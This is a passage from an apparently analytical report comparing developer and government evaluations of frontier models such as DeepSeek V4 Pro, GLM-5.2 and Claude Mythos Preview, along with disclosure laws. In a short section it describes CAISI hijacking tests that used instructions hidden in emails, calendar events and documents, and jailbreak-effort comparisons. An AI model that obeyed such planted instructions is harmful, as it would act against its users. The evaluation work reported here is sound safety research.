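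The developer's choice of benchmarks could also have produced the gap. The main comparison table in *DeepSeek-V4* omits ARC-AGI-2 and has no cyber benchmark, and these are two of the three tests on which CAISI found the model weak. The table does include tests on which other models did better. V4 Pro comes first in three of the 22 results, and on Apex, a set of hard mathematics problems, its reported score is 38%, compared with 61% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

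Still, a benchmark's absence from DeepSeek's report does not predict a poor score. Seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks are missing from the report, and DeepSeek beats Opus 4.6 on four of them (the three mathematics tests and FrontierScience). The full table is a better guide than CAISI's chart of the disagreement, which makes the contrast look cleaner than it is by showing DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside a set from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek lags.

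CAISI's own choices matter as well, especially its weights. It gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and divides each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test in the table, so it counts three times as much as any one mathematics test. A simple average of the nine scores puts GPT-5.5 ahead of DeepSeek by 14 points, 87% to 72% before rounding. Averaging within each domain first widens the lead to 20 points, 83% to 63%. (CAISI's full calculation also includes older benchmarks, so its actual weights differ somewhat.)

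Neither method is wrong. Equal domain weights stop three nearly identical mathematics tests from dominating the result, but they also give abstract puzzles as much weight as all of software engineering, so a company buying a coding agent would not choose equal weights.

Finally, the results may differ because the developer and the government set up the test differently. DeepSeek and CAISI both tested V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified. Their GPQA-Diamond scores agree, at 90.1% and 90%, but on SWE-Bench Verified DeepSeek reports 80.6% and CAISI 74%. For Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reports 80.8% and CAISI 79%. Opus 4.6 therefore leads V4 Pro by 0.2 points in DeepSeek's comparison and by 5 points in CAISI's.

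DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens, the amount of text the model can see at once. CAISI set a budget of 500,000 "weighted" tokens. Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and everything it reads, including rereading, counts at a further 2%. A run that wrote 100,000 tokens, read 400,000 new ones and read 10 million in total would use 392,000 of the budget. This cap could cut off a model that works at length, though CAISI does not report how often V4 Pro reached it. The set-up might account for a few points on the agent tests, but probably not for 34 points on PortBench, where the budget was twice as large.

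### Can the eight-month figure be trusted?

Two precautions strengthen CAISI's result. CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the tests on which DeepSeek did well. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty installation. As with GLM-5.2, though, matching a score on a short-answer test is weak evidence that the installation works properly on long agent tasks.

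A benchmark suite fixed in advance can still be poorly chosen, and CAISI's suite keeps changing. Its December 2025 table for Kimi K2 Thinking had eight benchmarks, which did not include PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 or CTF-Archive-Diamond. By July 2026, CAISI had added and then dropped ARC-AGI-2, and had added ExploitBench. Harder tests have to replace saturated ones, but the difference between a lag of eight months in one report and six in another may then come from the change in tests.

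That older table also complicates the comparison with GPT-5. V4 Pro beat the scores CAISI gave GPT-5 in December on four benchmarks, with 74% to GPT-5's 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% to 87% on GPQA-Diamond, 96% to 92% on SMT 2025 and 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME 2025. The set-ups may have changed between the two reports. Even so, if V4 Pro is only as capable as GPT-5 overall, it must have done worse than GPT-5 on other tests. The May table doesn't include GPT-5, so readers can't tell which tests those were. CAISI could show this by publishing GPT-5's score on each benchmark, and it has promised a fuller account of its methods.

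Outsiders cannot check the PortBench results, but they can partly check the other two disputed tests. Researchers can rerun CTF-Archive-Diamond, and the ARC Prize Foundation publishes its own ARC-AGI-2 scores. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models* noted that the official scores are about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, compared with CAISI's 63% and 79%. CAISI averages the scores differently, and its method gave both American models about 6 points less, so there is no sign here that the method favoured them.

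The same discussion gives a reason to think the lag on ARC-AGI-2 is shorter than eight months. By the threshold method, a score of 46% would match V4 Pro with closed models from November 2025, a lag of about five months.

DeepSeek's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond is also partly an estimate. CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used item response theory to predict the results on the rest. It does not state how many it ran, and its July table gives the score without a margin of error. The estimate affects the size of the gap, but DeepSeek still trails when this benchmark is excluded, averaging 45% on the other two disputed tests, against 62% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5.

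CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in American models being ahead, and that is a reason to look for testers elsewhere. Britain's AISI tested V4 Pro only on cyber tasks. On AISI's 70 short tasks, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it came out. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

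Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That can be consistent with an eight-month lag, because a small percentage can correspond to a long time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks in one index and finds that the best open-weight models have been 8 points behind since January 2026. GPT-5.5 scores 158 on that index, so 8 points is about 5% of its score, yet Epoch AI equates the gap with an average lag of four months.

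Converting scores to months adds uncertainty. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 is about eight months behind if matched with GPT-5 and about five if matched with Gemini 3 Pro, although the three scores are within 4 points of each other and their intervals overlap. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates one difficulty for each benchmark, whereas CAISI's estimates one for each task, so the two indexes would not agree exactly even with identical data.

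| Estimate | Evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's scores for V4 Pro, as CAISI reads them | Benchmarks that DeepSeek reported | About 2 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek's own judgement of its reasoning results | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, for the best open-weight models | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI, for V4 Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, for V4 Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
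| CAISI, for V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks in five domains | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, for the best open-weight models | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| The same | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

A two-month gap is the outlier in this table, and DeepSeek never claimed it. Eight months is near the upper end but not unreasonable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* calls DeepSeek's estimate of 3 to 6 months broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. That is a little generous, since seven months is outside DeepSeek's range. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, written by China specialists, also quotes DeepSeek's estimate but adds that the gap "feels further". An official who needs an estimate for V4 Pro could reasonably use five to eight months, with the longer end for long, unfamiliar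 tasks.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 is easier to use because it prints the developer's claims next to CAISI's results. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, and that its coding capability was roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 "under similar token consumption".

CAISI agreed that the first claim was probably true and disputed the second. These are its coding and cyber scores, in percent, with standard errors. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

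| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | – | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |

The agreement on the first claim depends on CAISI counting both software engineering and cyber tasks as coding. On the two software engineering tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are too close to rank, with GLM-5.2 ahead by 1.7 points on one and behind by 2.1 on the other. GLM-5.2's lead in coding comes from the capture-the-flag challenges, where DeepSeek's score is partly estimated. This evidence gives a buyer little reason to prefer GLM-5.2 for ordinary programming.

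CAISI cited PortBench against the second claim. GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower on it than even Opus 4.6, which scored 60% in the May report. GLM-5.2 is also 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, which anyone can run, whereas Z.ai could object that nobody outside the US government can inspect PortBench. DeepSeek scored about 7 points lower on SWE-Bench Verified in CAISI's set-up than in DeepSeek's own. If CAISI's set-up lowered GLM-5.2's score by the same amount and didn't lower Opus 4.8's, GLM-5.2 would still be about 5 points behind.

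Z.ai's claim was about performance at similar token consumption, while CAISI gave every model the same maximum budget. A model that uses fewer tokens than another under the same cap might look better on Z.ai's measure. CAISI would have to publish each model's token use to settle this. The July table also has no results for Opus 4.7, the lower of Z.ai's two reference points, so it cannot show whether GLM-5.2 was close to it.

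The mathematics results were not in dispute. GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3% on the three tests and Opus 4.8 averaged 96.7%. Z.ai's recommended prompt made a difference of 5 to 10% on these tests. The results for DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 match those from May, before GLM-5.2 came out, so CAISI probably tested those two without Z.ai's prompt. Using the developer's prompt is the right way to find out what its model can do, but a change in the prompt's wording could turn a tie on these tests into a clear loss or a narrow win.

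Overall, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, CAISI placed it level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI used different questions and also matched it with Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, so the finding of a four-month lag does not depend on either government's choice of questions. On The Last Ones, AISI matched it with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

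Even one institute's figures can change. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench on 8 July, and UK AISI / CAISI scored it at 24% on 23 July. The difference is almost three times the standard error of the first score, so the set-up or the scoring had probably changed. A difference that small between two organisations therefore does not mean much.

### Resolving a conflict

Suppose the company looking for a coding agent is choosing between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. The developer's results show a tie, but the government's show a clear gap. The company could work through the conflict as follows.

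1. **Find the developer's exact claim.** A government summary may make it stronger, as CAISI's two-month reading did, or answer a slightly different claim, as with token consumption for GLM-5.2.
2. **Start with the benchmarks that both sides ran.** If their scores for the same model differ by more than about two standard errors, compare the prompts, budgets and agent software before suspecting either side of bias.
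3. **Set aside tests that both models have nearly mastered.** For this pair, that removes the three mathematics tests and leaves six benchmarks.
4. **Look for a third model with the same pattern.** GPT-5.4 mini's similar fall on PortBench is a reason not to accuse DeepSeek of contamination on that evidence alone.
5. **Recalculate the result without the disputed parts.** Drop any estimated score, then any private test, and try equal weights. A conclusion that survives all three is fairly safe. DeepSeek's deficit against Opus 4.6 survives the first, but without the private and semi-private tests it mostly disappears.
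6. **Find a tester with different interests and different questions.** Another government or a research group will do, provided it did not simply reuse the same data.
7. **Give most weight to the tests closest to the intended work.** Here those are SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench, where Opus 4.6 leads by 5 and 16 points. The company should favour the first figure if its agent will mainly fix faults, and the second if it will rewrite whole programs.

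If the answer still matters and is still unclear, the company can run both models on its own past tasks, which neither developer is likely to have seen. It would need about 150 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 44% and 60%. It would need more than a thousand per model to detect a 5-point difference, like the one on SWE-Bench Verified.

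## What each document leaves out

A developer and a government can disagree only about abilities that both have tested and published results on, which are often few. The documents that Anthropic and UK AISI published on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 barely overlap.

### Two documents on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card is about 245 pages long, while UK AISI's report is a web post of roughly a thousand words. The page counts below come from the card's table of contents.

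| Subject | Pages in Anthropic's card | In UK AISI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 13 | No |
| Automation of AI research | 14 | No |
| Cyber | 7 | The whole report |
| Alignment, including honesty and destructive actions | 91 | No |
| Model welfare | 39 | No |
| General capabilities and contamination | 15 | No |
| Staff impressions of the model | 20 | No |
| Appendix, including refusals, user wellbeing, bias and prompt injection | 27 | No |

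The length of a chapter in the system card is a poor guide to how much its subject mattered for the release. Anthropic writes that it restricted access to the model largely because of its cyber abilities, yet the cyber chapter is less than a fifth as long as the chapter on model welfare. Anthropic put much of its cyber evidence in a separate technical post and its detailed assessment of misalignment risk in a separate risk update, so an official who files only the card would have an incomplete record of Anthropic's evidence.

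The card also has gaps that a longer document might not fill. Anthropic describes the training data as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but does not name the datasets or give quantities. The contents list has no heading for price, energy use or service reliability. Those subjects may not belong in a safety document, but a buyer will have to look for them elsewhere.

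UK AISI's post is short, but it states the number of runs and the token budget behind each chart. On The Last Ones, for example, it ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each with up to 100 million tokens. It ran three older models 15 times with up to 10 million tokens, but only five times with up to 100 million.

The institute does not state which checkpoint it tested, whether any safeguards were on, how many capture-the-flag tasks it used, or the error margin on its headline score for expert tasks. It also doesn't say whether Anthropic saw a draft. Anthropic's card is clearer about which model was tested. Anthropic states near the start that all results come from the final version of the model with safeguards on, unless otherwise stated.

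Both organisations admit different kinds of limits. UK AISI's mostly concern its tests. For example, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a test range built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes first. The institute points out that this failure does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

The government report leaves out two admissions that Anthropic makes. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but it holds that view "with less confidence than for any prior model". It also warns that its current methods could easily be inadequate to prevent catastrophic behaviour in much more advanced systems.

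Government bodies may have tested more than cyber capabilities. Anthropic's outside testers, some of them governmental, also covered loss of control, weapons and manipulation, but the card's introduction does not identify which group tested what. If a government body tested those areas, the public has to rely on what Anthropic chose to include in the card.

### Measuring the gaps across many models

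Mythos Preview could be unusual because its release was restricted. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked for missing information across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

To work out what a good report should contain, the researchers first screened 748 papers on AI evaluation, kept 52 and extracted 730 recommendations from them. They turned the recommendations likely to leave a trace in published documents into a set of fields, such as the scoring rule and the prompt. They refined the system through interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, then used software to check which fields had been filled in for about 102,000 published results.

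At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. These settings include the prompt template, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Where a developer and an outside group both reported a result, the outside group filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developer 0.0%. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its own documentation fields filled in.

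Independent checks were also rare. 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The gap between DeepSeek's and CAISI's scores for V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified fits that pattern.

The study's 102,000 results cover at most 2.8% of the about 3.7 million possible pairings of its 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Many of the missing pairs would make no sense, such as a text-only model on an image recognition test. Even so, a developer can choose not to report results on a very large number of benchmarks.

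These figures probably make developers look worse than they are. Reuel and colleagues took their data from structured databases, so a company that explains its settings in the text of a system card may get no credit. OpenAI, for instance, describes fairly thoroughly how it ran CVE-Bench. The study also counts each model once, regardless of how many people use it, so the totals may reflect obscure models more than GPT-5.5 or Claude.

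The study is more convincing on why a score is hard to use without details of the test. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" refers to the accuracy that the testing company Artificial Analysis reported on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. Another source could truthfully publish a different number under the same name.

Reporting standards could help, but the existing ones cover only parts of the problem. Reuel and colleagues compared their system with 15 earlier tools, including STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They found that STREAM covers part of what a report needs and has no system for storing results or monitoring compliance. They also note that developers have seldom adopted documentation schemes that require filling in new forms by hand.

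### Small omissions in a long card

The GPT-5.5 card discloses that OpenAI did not run six of the 40 CVE-Bench challenges. The gap still limits what the score means, because the model's score on the full set would be 15 percentage points higher if it solved all six than if it failed them all. OpenAI was right to disclose the number of missing challenges, since readers need it to calculate that range.

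In that card, OpenAI also attributes a fall in one score to the grader, so readers need to know whether the company regraded the older model's answers in the same way. The conclusion of the section on AI self-improvement names the previous model. This is probably an editing slip, but anyone relying on the conclusion should ask OpenAI to confirm that it applies to GPT-5.5.

### Subjects on which a developer publishes nothing

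In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI records that Z.ai published no results of its own on cyber, agent security or safeguards. CAISI's tests gave mixed results, so the omission is not clear evidence that Z.ai was hiding poor results.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did well in CAISI's agent security tests. CAISI tried to hijack the model with instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 publicly available attacks, and never succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the American closed models.

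The results on safeguards were worse. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved writing working exploits. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

Since Z.ai left out a good result along with the bad ones, it may not have run these tests, or may have thought its customers cared more about coding. The biology test in CAISI's report measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct, so a model that confidently gives useless instructions could look dangerous.

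### What governments publish

Governments also choose what to release. AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had tested over 30 models and had until then mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies. The Trends Report published a selection of results, combined to show general trends.

That selection left out some of the details most useful to a buyer. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse, but it calls them only Model A and Model B. Naming the weaker system would have directed attackers to it and might have made its developer less willing to cooperate with AISI. But without the names, the comparison is little help to a company choosing between two suppliers.

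In the United States, officials above CAISI, the testing body, ordered it in June to pause its public reports. The pause was meant to apply while officials carried out a new executive order on AI security. According to Gizmodo, the pause followed growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside government.

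Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within weeks. In a letter of 26 June, he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the National Security Agency should have a role in assessing these models, but argued that published findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid insecure products. Both CAISI reports he cited as examples were about DeepSeek.

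CAISI continued to report on Chinese models, and NIST has since listed guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing. In November, NIST also asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). None of these is an evaluation of an American model.

There are still some government results for American models in places where a buyer might not look. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on nine benchmarks, and compares GPT-5.5 and several Opus models on hijacking and refusals. The Kimi K3 report is less helpful because, in its text, UK AISI / CAISI describe the leading American models as a group, which reached step 28.5 of The Last Ones on average. They also updated the page on 12 August without explaining there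 what had changed, whereas Anthropic lists its corrections at the front of the Mythos Preview card.

Results can also reach the public through a partner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the renamed US center. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best at about 67%. Models often answered even when they had recognised that a question could have harmful uses. Scale earns money by building AI tests and would like to build more for the government, so it has an interest in showing that the tests reveal problems. That is no reason to doubt the scores, but they are Scale's results and not a government finding.

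### The unpublished testing framework

The White House has also kept its testing rules secret. Officials announced on 3 August that they had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that they had not released the document, the measures it uses or the date companies would start using it. The tests assess hacking ability, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that open models would be exempt.

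The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right called for its release, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

The government handed over 132 pages of records in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as "Very partly" revealed. The government and Protect Democracy also reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

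The refusal covered 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government had to describe each record without revealing its contents, and the descriptions are informative in themselves:

| Records | Pages | Date | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
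| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The 28 messages identify "trusted partners" whom the government had cleared to use a model before its release. The government says it took these names from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. Officials were therefore clearing customers for early access by late June, more than a month before the date on the framework. The descriptions do not show whether officials turned anyone down, which companies take part or what the framework requires. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

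### Which secrets are worth keeping

The security argument is much stronger for some of this material than for the rest. It is strongest for test questions, because keeping them secret helps prevent contamination and because questions about weapons could themselves be dangerous. Scale kept DualChem's questions private partly to prevent contamination.

There is also a case for withholding some results, because a rival state might learn from a detailed account of an unreleased model's abilities which model is worth stealing. Once a model is public, however, attackers can learn much of this by trying it. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview in April without describing how to carry out any of the attacks, and CAISI published the same model's cyber scores in July, after the pause began, so it is hard to argue that scores at that level of detail are too dangerous to publish.

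Secrecy is hardest to justify for the framework's rules. Publishing an exact threshold might tempt a developer to keep its model's measured score just below it, and might show other governments which abilities worry the United States most. But the developers with the most reason to game the threshold seem to have seen the framework already. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If open models are exempt, being left out may do their developers little harm for now. A small company building a closed model would be at a greater disadvantage, since it could not prepare for tests whose rules it had never seen.

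Protect Democracy's main concern is favouritism. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get access, with no outside oversight. The descriptions of the 28 messages partly support the claim about customers. The claim about companies goes further than the public evidence, because the government describes the framework as voluntary and nobody outside can check how voluntary it is in practice. Publishing the seven pages, with any sensitive thresholds removed, would do much to settle that question.

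### What a missing result means

How much a missing result should worry a reader depends on why it is missing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would do badly on some safety test. The developer runs the test and publishes 90% of good results but only 50% of bad ones. If it publishes nothing, the chance that the model did badly is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 56%.

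Now suppose that there was only an even chance that the developer ran the test at all. Most of the missing results then come from tests that never happened, and the chance that the model would do badly is only about 25%. These percentages are invented, but they show how much depends on the reason for the gap:

| Situation | Chance of a bad result, if nothing is published |
|---|---|
| The developer certainly ran the test and prefers to publish good results | 56% |
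| The same developer may or may not have run the test | 25% |
| A government ran the test and withholds 60% of alarming results and 20% of reassuring ones | 43% |
| A government publishes no reports on models from that country, whatever the result | 20% |

Z.ai's missing results on agent security seem closest to the second row. A stronger warning sign would be a test that a developer reported for its previous model but dropped for the new one, because the company knows how to run it. The company may have an innocent reason, such as the test having become too easy, but it should state that reason. Comparing the tables of contents of two successive system cards is a quick way to find dropped tests.

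The lack of recent CAISI reports on American models seems to fit the last row best. If the pause applies to every American model, the absence of a report on GPT-5.5 is neither alarming nor reassuring. If officials are deciding case by case, the third row applies instead. Outsiders cannot currently tell which is happening. To interpret UK AISI's 2024 decision to withhold its biology results, a reader would likewise need to know whether the institute would have published reassuring ones.

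Selection also affects the published results. In the first example, bad results make up 20% of all test results but only 12% of those the developer publishes. Someone who averaged the published results would therefore think the models were safer than they are, even if every published number was correct.

Testing bodies could remove some of this uncertainty without revealing any findings by publishing a list of the models they have tested, with the date and subject of each test. Readers could then tell a test that never took place from a withheld result. Models whose existence is still secret could be added to the list when they are released.

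## How regulators and developers use the evidence at release

Laws now partly determine whether a developer may leave a result out of its system card. The European Union and three US states have passed laws on what developers of the most powerful models must disclose, and the EU's and California's are already in force. In June 2026, the US government set up a voluntary testing scheme by executive order. That month it also blocked foreigners from using one company's new models and persuaded another company to limit a release.

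### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers these models. The Code's drafters expected this part to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

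A developer that signs the Code must give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report on each such model. The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, when that reasoning would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead. It must also supply all test results that bear on those risks, the scoring methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A report on GPT-5.5 written to this standard should include a figure that OpenAI left out of its system card, the number of successes in the 16 attempts on each of its simulated networks.

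The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. It may send the report through a secure channel, so it can meet this duty without publishing it. The developer can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The interim version must contain the reasons for release but not the detailed test results, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

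Developers that sign the Code must get outside testing, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the process, which depends partly on the new model scoring no higher on relevant benchmarks. It can also skip testing if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty. The evaluators need expertise and good information security, but need not work for a government.

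The Code also addresses rushed testing by giving 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. SecureBio had 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra before it delivered its final report, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. A shorter test isn't automatically a breach, but three days would be hard to defend as adequate.

Developers must give the AI Office any available reports by their outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The AI Office should therefore often see an evaluator's own report when the public sees only the developer's summary.

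The AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and require developers to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, a power described in ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a less authoritative guide.

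Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines for supplying incorrect or misleading information, among other grounds. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers well, for example to read random samples of a model's outputs. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later report that recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

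### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

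California does not require outside testing, but a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes its approach to using third parties. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as committing to external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". These commitments are weak because a company could release a model with no outside test and still argue that it had kept them.

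California's disclosure rule is also undemanding. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved but does not have to publish their reports. A summary without scores, like OpenAI's account of CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5, is therefore probably enough to comply.

SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A false claim about how often a coding agent deletes files would usually fall outside this law, though other laws on false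 advertising might cover it.

New York's Governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same transparency report requirement and ban on false statements as SB 53, and also lets developers use a system card as the report. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

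Illinois requires an annual independent audit, which California and New York do not (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start on 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded the Governor's signature, prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer also may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

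The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but does not have to test the model. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit by following it. The audit should still catch a developer that never ran a test it had promised, which is very hard for outsiders to detect. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which could reduce the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found in published results.

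| Regime | Required document | Who sees it | Outside testing | Maximum penalty, including for false statements | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | Model Report | The AI Office | Compulsory for signatories, with two exceptions | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report or system card | The public, with redactions | Not required | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
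| New York RAISE Act | The same | The public, with redactions | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus an annual audit report | The public, with redactions | An audit of compliance, but no required test of the model | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### The United Kingdom

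Testing in Britain is voluntary. In a 2025 statement reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the EU drafting group praised UK AISI's recruitment and said that AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce".

The British position could change, because the government announced in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Parliament may have acted on that plan since then, so the current position is worth checking.

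### The US executive order of 2 June 2026

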